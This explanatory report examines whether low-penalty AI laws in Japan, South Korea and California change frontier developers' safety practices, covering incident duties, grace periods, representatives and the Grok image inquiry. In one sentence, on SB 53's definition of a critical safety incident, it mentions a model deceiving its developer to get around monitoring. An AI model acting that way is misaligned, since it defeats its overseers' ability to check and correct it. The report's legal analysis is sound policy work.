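# Low-penalty AI framework laws and their effect on frontier developers

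## What a low-penalty AI law is and what would count as an effect

A low-penalty AI law is a binding statute on artificial intelligence with no penalties, or with penalties that are trivial compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no fines for private companies. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in full force since January 22, 2026, caps fines at about $20,000. Other governments have often relied on public promises from the companies instead of a statute. People disagree about whether these laws or promises change how the companies that build the most capable AI models handle safety, and the question is hard to test.

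Both statutes are framework laws, which set goals, institutions and general duties and leave most of the detail to decrees, plans and guidelines. The Korean word for such a statute literally means "basic act", so South Korea's law is called both a basic act and a framework act in English. The second name appears in *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. This pattern shows in the amended text of January 2026 from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), where 17 of the 46 articles are in the chapter on developing AI technology and industry, six carry the main duties of businesses and two deal with penalties.

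The details that a framework law leaves out can matter. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the Korean ministry used its rule-making power to shift the act's protection from everyone an AI system affects to the system's users, without amending the statute.

### The companies and the practices at issue

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, defines one as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law calls a frontier developer "large" if it also has annual revenue above $500 million. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither Japan nor South Korea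 is home to a frontier developer by California's compute measure. Both countries are therefore writing rules for models that foreign companies build elsewhere.

The relevant safety practices are fairly few. Developers run capability tests to find out whether a model can do dangerous things, such as help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack without supervision. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of these documents from the twelve developers that published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. When a new model comes out, the developer usually also publishes a model report,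 often called a "system card", that summarizes the tests and their results.

Other practices are less visible. Developers guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. They can report to an authority when a model causes serious harm or escapes control. They can also let outsiders test a model or check the company's own tests. Rules rarely require outside evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verification in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party. Some do both.

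SB 53 covers all of these practices, mostly by requiring developers to describe them. A large developer must publish a framework explaining its approach to matters such as capability thresholds, weight security and outside assessment, and must then follow that framework. The law does not specify how dangerous a model has to be before the developer withholds it.

### The instruments in order of force

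Ranked by the heaviest direct sanction for a violation, the instruments run as follows:

- **Voluntary commitment:** a company makes a public promise, often to a government, and faces no legal penalty for breaking it.
- **Statute without penalties (Japan):** the government relies on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, describe it.
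- **Statute with small fines (South Korea):** the ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won, about $20,000.
- **Disclosure law with larger fines (California):** the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.
- **Law with fines tied to turnover (European Union):** the maximum grows with the company's worldwide sales.

Japan's and South Korea's laws are clearly low-penalty, while California's is borderline. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty is 0.004 percent of annual revenue in South Korea and 0.2 percent per violation in California. Both percentages fall as revenue grows.

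The ranking is crude because the Korean ministry can also issue corrective or suspension orders, and suspending an activity could cost a large company far more than the fine. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and commitments that set out what companies should do but that no authority can directly enforce. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully than binding legislation does. Companies may also feel bound to follow it. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". That is one anonymous interview, and the expert's example was telecommunications suppliers, so it is weak evidence about an AI developer based in San Francisco.

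Weak instruments are also the norm outside the countries where frontier developers are based. In the same twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, only 22 percent of provisions on general-purpose AI are in binding law.

### Three levels of effect

Suppose a country passes a law requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. A developer could respond by adding a page about incidents to its safety framework and naming a contact person. That is paper compliance if the company publishes or files what the law requires without changing how it builds, tests or releases models. Practice changes if the developer starts logging failures that its engineers used to fix quietly, and sends the authority a report it would otherwise have kept to itself. Risk falls only if someone uses such reports to fix a weakness, at that company or a competitor, before the same failure hurts people.

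Evidence for one level is weak evidence for the next. A year without any incident reports could mean that nothing went wrong, that nobody looked, or that what went wrong fell outside the definition of an incident. The last is a real possibility under SB 53, which counts the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even without injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found no duty to report near misses.

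Paper compliance can still have some value. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists several groups that can use a public assessment of these documents: regulators looking for gaps in the law, investors judging their exposure, and companies that build on someone else's model and may inherit its liabilities. All of them need to see what a developer has promised and when the promise changed.

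Zhu traced commitments from one version of a framework to the next and asked whether a reader would learn of each material change from the developer's own account of the revision. For 64 percent of the changes, the reader would not learn what had changed and in which direction. The figure fell to 30 percent on a more generous test that gave credit for naming the general area of a change. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The results also depend heavily on how specific an account must be to count as informing the reader.

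Most comparative research on AI law codes what the texts require, so it does not reach any of the three levels. Schwab and colleagues write that they do not observe whether companies make reports or whether authorities act on them, and Prabhakar and colleagues do not treat a documented commitment as proof of compliance. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged it too early to assess in detail how the new EU, Korean and Californian requirements would affect risk management or actual risk.

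### Why attribution is hard

A law has had an effect if it led to an attributable change, meaning a change in practice that would not have happened, or not as soon, without that law. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, and estimating it is unusually difficult here because several laws took effect close together. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the Korean act followed three weeks later. A developer that tightened its testing in February 2026 had three new legal reasons to do so, in addition to any pressure from customers or fear of an accident. The list of legal reasons keeps growing. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article from November 2026, described Australia's plans to require risk assessments and incident reports, and New York's registration of companies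 ahead of its own law.

The same few companies face all these rules, and they sell much the same models everywhere. Schwab and colleagues report two opposed views of how developers will respond. In one, a developer trains a single model and changes only the paperwork for each market. In the other, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so customising models for each market would cost too much and the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that sign it. If the second view is right, users in Seoul and Tokyo could get safer models because of European rules, without any contribution from their own laws. A researcher who looked only at South Korea would see practice improve after the new law and might wrongly credit the law.

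Much of the relevant conduct is also hidden from the public. In California, incident reports and the summaries of internal risk assessments that large developers send to the state are exempt from the public records law. The first anonymised, aggregated report on incidents is not due until January 2027. Developers may black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though they must give the reason where they can.

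A law may also require only what a company already does, in which case the company will comply fully but the law will have had no effect on it. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the use and publication of safety frameworks. It legislated because not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently.

A simple before-and-after comparison can also miss an effect that a law did have. Of the 306 material changes that Zhu traced in existing commitments, 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If safety policies tend to loosen over time, a law could do good by slowing the loosening, and the comparison would still show no improvement or even a decline. The effects attributable to a law can therefore include commitments that a company kept but would otherwise have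 dropped.

### What evidence would help

Changes in developers' behavior that cluster around one law's start date, and around no other event, suggest that the law had an effect. Zhu applied a version of this approach to SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks. On the stricter test, 60 percent of changes went unexplained in the three revisions completed before the law took effect, and 67 percent in the five completed after it. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few cases, but the results so far don't support the expectation that the duty would make revisions easier to follow.

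A law's effect is easier to identify when its duties exist in only one country, because no other law can explain why a company met them. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to the ministry. *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, ZDNet Korea, 2026) reports that by August 7, 2026, more than six months after the act took effect, only Anthropic had done both. Google had applied and was still completing its paperwork, and OpenAI had not finished reporting. Industry sources attributed the delay partly to the companies' existing contacts with the ministry, which made the formal step seem less urgent. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that the ministry had also indicated a one-year grace period before it would impose fines. Anthropic's filing is almost certainly a result of the Korean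 act, but it is not evidence of how the company tests its models.

California shows the same trade-off, and in general the shallowest effects seem to be the easiest to attribute to a law. Anthropic has a separate compliance document that promises a justification within thirty days of any material update, in wording that Zhu found to follow SB 53 almost verbatim. The statute clearly influenced the text, but comparing the texts cannot show whether it also affected what happens in the company's laboratories.

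Comparing covered and uncovered companies could reveal more. Under SB 53, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about new models, but need not publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. If companies just above the revenue threshold test more thoroughly than those just below it, the law may be the reason. But very few companies train models at this scale, and the smaller ones also have less money and fewer safety staff, which could explain the difference too. Testimony from employees may be more useful than any statistical comparison, since they can know why a practice changed. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the act.

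There are three main views about the effects of low-penalty AI laws. The first is that small penalties change little, because a company that can easily pay the fine has no reason to give up anything valuable. The second is that weak laws work by other means, such as reputation, government purchasing, the courts and regular contact with officials. The third is that a weak law matters less for its direct effects than for what it leads to or prevents, especially whether a stronger law follows.

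## South Korea's AI Basic Act and its first year in force

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, and the act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies had the year in between to prepare, as the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) announced when the act passed, but they received most of the practical details late. The ministry had planned to release a draft of the enforcement decree, the presidential order that sets out the act's detailed rules, by the end of June 2025. Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) writes in an assessment for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that the first draft came out in September and a revised one in November. According to a newsletter on the website of the legal directory Chambers, the ministry published the final decree and five sets of guidelines only as the act took effect.

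Korean startups felt rushed. Lee cites a December 2025 survey in which 98 percent of 101 local AI startups did not feel ready to comply. Large foreign developers were better placed because they had been discussing the act with the government since before it took effect, according to 이's August 2026 article on domestic representatives.

The National Assembly amended the act twice before it took effect. The three articles it has added deal with the cost of using AI products and with research institutes. The English table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) lists all three in the chapter on promoting the industry.

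### Who owes which duties

The act covers AI developers, which build and provide AI, and AI-using operators, which offer products or services that run on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a Korean law firm's guide for the content industry, gives OpenAI and the Korean internet company Naver as examples of developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service, as an example of an operator. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no obligations under the act. One company can be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. The act also applies to systems outside South Korea that affect the Korean market or Korean users, so it can cover a developer with no office or server in the country.

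The first set of duties concerns transparency. Operators must tell users in advance that a product uses generative or high-impact AI, and they must label what generative AI produces. The label can be visible, audible or machine-readable, such as a watermark or metadata. An operator that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. Deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, sound or video that people could mistake for the real thing, always need a label that people can clearly recognise. The notice and labelling duties do not apply where the use of AI is obvious or where a company uses AI only internally.

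Andrew Eichen, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads the ministry's guidelines as placing these duties entirely on the company that deals with the user. Under this reading, a developer that only sells its model to other businesses does not have to provide a label to Korean users. OpenAI must provide one for ChatGPT because it runs the service itself. The duty concerns what users see, so a company can meet it without testing a model for dangerous capabilities or protecting its weights.

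The second set covers high-impact AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that companies or public bodies use in certain fields. CSET's translation lists ten of these fields, including drinking water, nuclear facilities, medical devices, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. The decree can add others.

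Before offering a product, a company has to work out whether it is high-impact. According to Eichen, a product is high-impact if it operates in a listed field and could really have a significant effect there. In many sectors, a product generally does not meet the second condition if a person with proper authority reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry. The draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to reply, Asia Business Daily reported in November 2025.

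Companies that offer high-impact AI must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users. They must also provide human supervision and keep records for five years. They must publish the main points on their websites, except for trade secrets. They must try to assess the effect on fundamental rights, and government agencies are supposed to favour products with such an assessment.

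Most of this affects frontier developers indirectly. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system becomes a developer and takes on a developer's duties. If a Korean firm used an American model to screen job applicants, the duties would fall mostly on the Korean firm. The American company could still face some pressure from its customers, since they can rely on measures their supplier has already taken. Eichen advises companies to ask their suppliers for the paperwork early.

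Late in the first year, companies still had trouble telling who falls under these rules. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that critics found the act unclear about who bears which duties. They also found the procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims inadequate for accidents caused by AI systems acting on their own.

### Article 32, step by step

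The third set of duties is aimed at frontier developers. Article 32 applies to what English accounts of the act call high-performance AI, and the duties fall on the company that trained the model. Another company can take on these duties by substantially changing the model, for example by fine-tuning it in a way that alters its range of uses or its risks. The act states the duties briefly, and most of the detail comes from guidelines that, as Eichen notes, interpret the law and are not binding.

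A developer first looks for errors, bias, security weaknesses, ways to misuse the model, and systemic risks. It draws on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

It then assesses each risk by factors such as how severe and likely the harm is and how well the company could manage it. A group with several kinds of expertise must make these assessments independently of the development, business and marketing teams. The developer documents them and updates them every quarter.

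The developer then reduces the risks, prioritizing the most severe and most likely. The process for approving plans to reduce them has to become stricter as the risk rises. After making a fix, the developer repeats the assessment to see whether it worked.

The developer must also define what counts as a safety incident, watch for incidents and early warning signs, appoint a dedicated response team and train its staff. It must report an incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it. An initial report on the response is due within seven days, and a report on how the company resolved the incident is due within 15.

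These terms are strict by international standards. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, as 김 noted in the November overview of frontier rules. The Korean definition of an incident is also fairly wide, and wider than SB 53's rule on loss of control. It requires a significant impact on life, safety, fundamental rights or public safety, but not death or injury, so a leak of sensitive personal data can count.

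Finally, the developer must submit the results to the science minister within three months of determining that a model meets the criteria for Article 32. It must file again within a month if a modification makes the model riskier or if new risks are discovered.

A company that followed the guidelines closely might have to change how it works, for instance by moving risk assessment out of the team that builds the model. But none of the steps requires the developer to withhold a model that reaches a set level of danger, or to get the ministry's approval before release. Developers submit the results to the ministry and have no duty to publish them like the one for high-impact AI. Outsiders therefore cannot compare a developer's filing in Seoul with the safety framework it publishes in California.

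### Which models the duty covers

The decree sets three tests, and a system has to meet all of them:

- **Training compute:** the developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations to train it.
- **Technology:** it uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- **Potential impact:** it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first test counts the total number of operations used in training. Some English accounts, including Eichen's and Lee's, give the figure as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed.

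California uses the same number but adds no test of technology or impact. Korea's two extra tests give a developer more room to argue that a model falls outside the rule. A model could be "state-of-the-art" at release and arguably no longer be so a year later. The impact test requires a judgment much like the one that already causes trouble for high-impact AI. Hanyang University law professor 선지원 told 조 (2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*) that people with different perspectives could disagree about what counts as a "significant effect" for high-impact AI. 선 wants the criteria set in binding law rather than in a ministry notice.

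There is no public record of the ministry treating any particular model as covered by Article 32. 김 sets out the three tests in a November overview but names no model that meets them. Shin & Kim's example of an AI developer is OpenAI, but that general category also includes companies far below the compute threshold.

The compute test probably does not exclude the leading models. Anthropic has published a compliance document for SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. If the ministry regards no model as covered, that is probably because the models do not meet the other two tests or because it has not yet examined the question. Outsiders can't settle the matter because developers rarely publish how much compute they used.

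The timing of the duty also seems to depend on the developer. The three-month filing period starts when somebody determines that a model meets the tests, and the developer is the one with the information to do that. A company that concludes in good faith that its model falls short on potential impact would file nothing, and the ministry would have to open an investigation to check that conclusion.

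### What a breach costs

Only some breaches lead directly to a fine, which the act caps at 30 million won. For the others, the ministry must first order the company to stop or correct the violation, and it can impose a fine only if the company ignores the order.

| Breach | First sanction | When the ministry can impose a fine |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a product uses generative or high-impact AI | Fine | Directly |
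| No domestic representative, where a foreign company needs one | Fine | Directly |
| No label on AI-generated output | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| No review or safeguards for high-impact AI | Corrective order | If the company ignores the order |
| Failure to manage risks, handle incidents or file results under Article 32 | Corrective or suspension order | If the company ignores the order |

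The ministry therefore cannot fine a company directly for breaching Article 32. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists a sanction for every duty except this one. Cooley also leaves the breach out of its list of finable conduct, which consists of failing to notify users, failing to appoint a representative, violating corrective orders and refusing government inspections.

Articles 40 and 43 provide the indirect route, as VentureSquare's guide for startups, *The Basic AI Act*, explains. If the ministry investigates and finds a violation, it orders the company to stop or correct it, and can fine the company up to 30 million won if it does not comply. A foreign company that pays such a fine must appoint a domestic representative, even if it would otherwise be too small to need one.

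Under the act, a missing AI label leads first to a corrective order. Lee overstates the sanction when discussing Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. In Lee's account, the act would do no more for the victims than require a watermark and fine xAI up to 30 million won if the label was missing. However, xAI would owe a fine only if it defied the corrective order or had also failed to tell users in advance that they were dealing with AI.

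Accounts of the power to suspend differ. Cooley says the ministry can order the suspension of a service that threatens safety, while VentureSquare presents suspension as one of the orders that can follow an investigation into a violation. On VentureSquare's account, if a model were dangerous but its developer had followed all the steps in Article 32, the ministry would have no violation on which to base an order.

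A foreign company needs a domestic representative if its AI services bring in 10 billion won a year (about $6.6 million). A company at that threshold would lose roughly 27 million won in revenue for each day its services were suspended, nearly as much as the maximum fine of 30 million won. The largest developers would lose far more. However, the fine for defying a suspension order is also capped at 30 million won, so the threat is serious mainly for a company that intends to obey or that fears other consequences of openly defying the government. There is no public record of the ministry using this power against an AI developer.

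### The grace period

In November 2025, when the ministry released its *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, it promised at least a year without fines. By the time the act took effect, the grace period also covered fact-finding investigations. Shin & Kim describe the exceptions as "very exceptional circumstances", such as loss of life or violations of human rights that cause serious social problems.

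Lawyers disagree about whether the grace period covers corrective orders. Shin & Kim say it does, while Eichen warns that the ministry can still issue them and that companies should not treat the year as a break from compliance. Both can be right if the ministry has kept the legal power to issue these orders but announced that it will generally not use it. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, similarly describes fines and investigations as generally deferred and links the pause to the ministry's policy of "minimum regulation".

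For Article 32, the pause on investigations matters more than the pause on fines. The ministry can fine a developer only after issuing an order, which follows an investigation. With investigations paused, a developer that ignored Article 32 throughout 2026 ran almost no risk of a sanction unless something went badly wrong. Companies also had no record of past enforcement from which to judge how the ministry would act later.

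The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest. Lee wrote in July that the act's effectiveness would depend partly on whether the ministry extended the grace period, and recommended phasing in enforcement with higher penalties instead. The first year therefore tests how developers respond to legal duties without enforcement, and provides little evidence of how they would respond if a regulator imposed small fines.

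### What foreign developers did

The best-documented response concerns domestic representatives. A foreign company with no address or office in South Korea must appoint one if it has annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won or at least a million daily users in the country. The representative files the results of the Article 32 work, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact and helps the company carry out its high-impact duties, according to *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* (이, 2026), a column by a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo. The company is responsible if the representative breaks the law in these tasks. The decree sets a flat fine of 20 million won (about $13,000) for failing to appoint a representative, however often the company offends.

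By early August only Anthropic had completed this step. The ministry did not accept the argument that a Korean subsidiary makes a representative unnecessary. An official told the reporter that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company that runs its service from a foreign headquarters may need a representative even if it has a subsidiary in Seoul. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file.

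Some people in the industry thought companies might also be delaying their filings in case the rules changed, because a bill from May 2026 would tighten the requirements for representatives. The ministry's standards were unfinished, and a government agency had only recently commissioned a study on how the system should work. These are plausible reasons to wait, but companies also faced no penalty for waiting during the grace period.

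Appointing a domestic representative may not make a developer much easier for the regulator to reach. South Korea has a similar requirement in its privacy law, which it tightened in October 2025. Before the change, the privacy regulator found that Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and 12 other foreign companies had appointed law firms or other separate companies even though they had Korean subsidiaries. It recommended that they appoint the subsidiaries instead.

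Anthropic also opened an office in Seoul in June 2026. Chris Ciauri, the company's head of international business, explained the move by calling South Korea one of the fastest-growing markets in the world, and said the team would cover sales, technology, policy and operations (이, 2026, *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동*). The policy staff may well deal with the act, but the opening is weak evidence that the law had any effect, because the market's growth is reason enough to open an office.

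The ministry's help desk had received 461 online requests for advice by late September, according to 조. Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system was high-impact. The remaining 132 covered all other topics, including any about Article 32. The published totals do not show whether any requests came from frontier developers. The large foreign companies had their own channels to the ministry and probably needed the desk less.

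Many of the questions about transparency concerned watermarks. Invisible watermarks appeal less to operators, who must still add a notice in text or speech when they use them. A legal expert said the duty should fall on the companies that develop the models, since they are the ones able to build in invisible marks, and a bill before the National Assembly would divide the duty along those lines. No public record shows whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic added labels for Korean users because of the act.

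There is also no public record of any developer filing results under Article 32. A company that decided on the first day that its model met the three tests would have had to file by about April 22, 2026. The act does not require filings to be published, so some could exist without anyone outside the ministry knowing. But an early filing seems unlikely for most foreign developers, because submitting the results is one of the representative's tasks, and more than three months after that date Google and OpenAI had not finished registering a representative. Meanwhile, members of the National Assembly had begun to propose amendments, including one whose sponsors argued that the act lacks adequate safety management for high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

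## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the duty to cooperate

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025. Most of it took effect on June 4, and the chapters on the government's AI plan and AI headquarters followed on September 1. The act has no counterpart to Article 32 of the Korean act, and it does not require a developer to test a model, report an accident or appoint a representative.

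The AI Promotion Act's main aim is to get Japan to use and build more AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, the government was responding to low adoption and investment. A Cabinet Office summary of the act cited a Stanford University index that ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment. The government wanted Japan to be the world's "most AI-friendly country" and deliberately left out strict rules and penalties that might discourage companies from experimenting.

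The official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization* (2025), has 28 articles. Ten of them set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which is chaired by the prime minister and includes every other cabinet minister. The headquarters drafts the national AI Basic Plan and coordinates policy, with the Cabinet Office as its staff. Under Article 25 it can request documents and explanations from public bodies, and it can ask anyone else to cooperate when it finds this "particularly necessary". It isn't a regulator, and the act gives it no way to compel a company to answer.

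The cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan on December 23, 2025, and the government began revising it about six months later. In June, Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft revision warned of cyberattacks that exploit AI, with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. Under Article 18, the plan sets out what the government should do, so it creates no new duties for companies. The July version, Japan's Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), is largely about adoption. It describes a generative AI service for 180,000 government employees and calls for AI in factories, hospitals and local government. On risk, the government promises "responsible agile governance", which combines legal rules, technical controls built into AI systems and better management inside organisations. The plan also calls for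 organisations to counter AI-enabled cyberattacks by using frontier models themselves to find and fix their weaknesses sooner.

### What companies owe the government

Article 7 is the only article aimed at businesses. It covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, and anyone who uses AI in a business. These businesses are to "endeavor" to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and they "must cooperate" with the measures of national and local governments.

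The first is a duty to endeavour, which is common in Japanese statutes. It obliges someone to work toward a goal but carries no penalty for failing to reach it. This act obliges companies to try to use more AI.

The Future of Privacy Forum treats the second duty as an effort duty too, an obligation to "endeavor to cooperate". The official translation uses that softer wording for research institutes in Article 6, but "must cooperate" for businesses. Without a sanction, the difference has little practical effect, but the firmer wording would let officials say that a company that ignored them had broken the law, not merely made too little effort. The duty also depends on what the government chooses to do, so if no government measure calls for testing before release, Article 7 does not require a developer to test.

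The act has no provision on foreign companies. However, the headquarters' December 2025 guidelines count overseas companies as AI business operators if they provide or use AI services in Japan, according to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026). The government therefore expects developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to cooperate, but unlike Korea's government, it has no local representative of these companies through whom to demand cooperation.

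The best-known Japanese precedent for effort duties is the Equal Employment Opportunity Act of 1985. It prohibited discrimination against women in dismissal and in some kinds of training and benefits. Employers only had to make an effort to treat women equally in recruitment, hiring, assignment and promotion. In 1997, parliament turned these effort duties into prohibitions, which took effect in 1999. It also allowed the labour minister to publish the names of employers that ignored a recommendation to stop discriminating.

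During the effort stage, many large companies replaced openly separate careers for men and women with a management track and a clerical track. Both were formally open to everyone, but most of the women these companies hired went into the clerical track. This was close to paper compliance, since personnel rules changed far more than women's careers did. Some women did enter management careers that had been closed to them, but the law was not the only cause, because companies were short of workers during the economic boom of the late 1980s.

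The employment act at least had a goal that officials could check. They could look at whom a company hired and promoted, and press it to do better. The AI Promotion Act gives officials no comparable standard for safety.

### From information to pressure

The government's only route to putting pressure on a particular company is Article 16, which has four steps:

1. The government collects information on how people develop and use AI, in Japan and abroad.
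2. It analyses cases in which someone has infringed citizens' rights or interests by using or developing AI for wrongful purposes or with inappropriate methods.
3. It considers what to do about such cases.
4. It gives guidance, advice or information to companies, research institutes and others, or takes "other necessary measures".

Article 16 does not authorise the government to fine a company, inspect its offices or order it to withdraw a model. It also doesn't mention publishing the names of companies, although many accounts of the act treat this as its main sanction. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a "name and shame" mechanism, but relies on Japanese news reports that the government would probably have the authority to publish names in serious cases. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* says that the government may publicly disclose information. The government's English outline of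 the act, published through Japanese Law Translation, lists "guidance, advice and announcement to business operators". "Announcement" could equally mean publication or the information that Article 16 requires the government to give companies.

The best legal basis for publishing names is probably the phrase "other necessary measures". Clifford Chance notes that its scope is not clearly defined, and that the December guidelines do not mention the naming measures the press had expected when the bill went to parliament. The act does not forbid publication, and a minister needs no special power to mention a company at a press conference. But the act has no procedure that would make naming a formal sanction, such as a finding of wrongdoing followed by a warning and a chance to reply. Japanese lawmakers did include such a power in the revised employment act and in the 2020 law on digital platforms.

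### Guidelines and the AI Safety Institute

Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and the headquarters published them on December 19, 2025. Clifford Chance reports that the guidelines neither define "appropriate" AI nor set mandatory standards. They encourage companies to run an AI management system, perhaps one that follows ISO/IEC 42001, to identify and reduce the risk that people will use their systems unlawfully, to explain where training data came from, and to consider tools such as watermarks. The firm adds that following the guidelines could help directors show they did their duty if something goes wrong.

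A frontier developer with a published safety framework already does some of this. The guidelines let each company decide what suits its circumstances, and they do not set a level of danger at which a developer should withhold a model.

An older document, the AI Guidelines for Business, is also voluntary. The communications and economy ministries first issued it in 2024 and released version 1.2 in March 2026. Hamamoto, in *¥1 Trillion and AI Agents*, treats that version as part of Japan's "soft-law" approach. In August 2026 an expert group began to revise the guidelines' account of AI risks. By its third meeting, on October 26, the group had moved from a draft list of risks to a draft classification and then to basic principles, according to *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The officials' briefing papers for all three meetings remained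 confidential, so companies outside the group could not study the proposals in detail.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) supplies much of the technical advice. It published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red teaming in 2024 (J-AISI, 2025), and it also evaluates models. However, the AI Promotion Act does not mention the institute or give anyone the power to demand a model for testing, so any access developers give it is voluntary.

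### The Grok inquiry

The main public test of the act came in January 2026, over Grok's "undressing" images. On January 3, Reuters reported that the chatbot was posting large numbers of them on X, Elon Musk's social network. Some showed minors, according to *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026).

Other governments pressed the company before Japan did so publicly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was complying with the law, according to National Technology News' *Japan 'launches government probe' into Grok*. That week the company restricted image generation to paying users. In the UK government's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called it "an insult" that Grok still allowed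 such images for people willing to pay. Indonesia then temporarily blocked Grok, French officials reported X to prosecutors and regulators, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act.

Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported the main change, which the company announced on Wednesday, January 14. The company had added technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The block covered all users on X, including paying users.

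Japan announced its inquiry on Friday, January 16. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reported that, according to Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, the Cabinet Office had asked X Corp to make immediate improvements and had received no reply. The government would consider every option, including legal measures, if the situation did not improve. Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, reported that guidance under the AI law was one possibility. The government was therefore still making requests and had not yet issued guidance under Article 16. Officials knew about the new restrictions but thought they had not fully contained the risk, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026).

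It is hard to credit the Japanese act with the change, because the company announced its block two days before Japan disclosed the request, and by then it still had not answered the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office may have written before January 14, and its request could then have added to the pressure. But the company already faced a formal investigation in Britain and a block in Indonesia, and either is a more obvious reason to act.

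Later improvements would be just as hard to attribute. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease and desist letter on the day of Onoda's announcement, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Attorney General investigation into xAI* (2026). Ten days later, the European Commission opened a formal inquiry into X under the EU's law on online platforms, according to Rankin's *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images* (2026).

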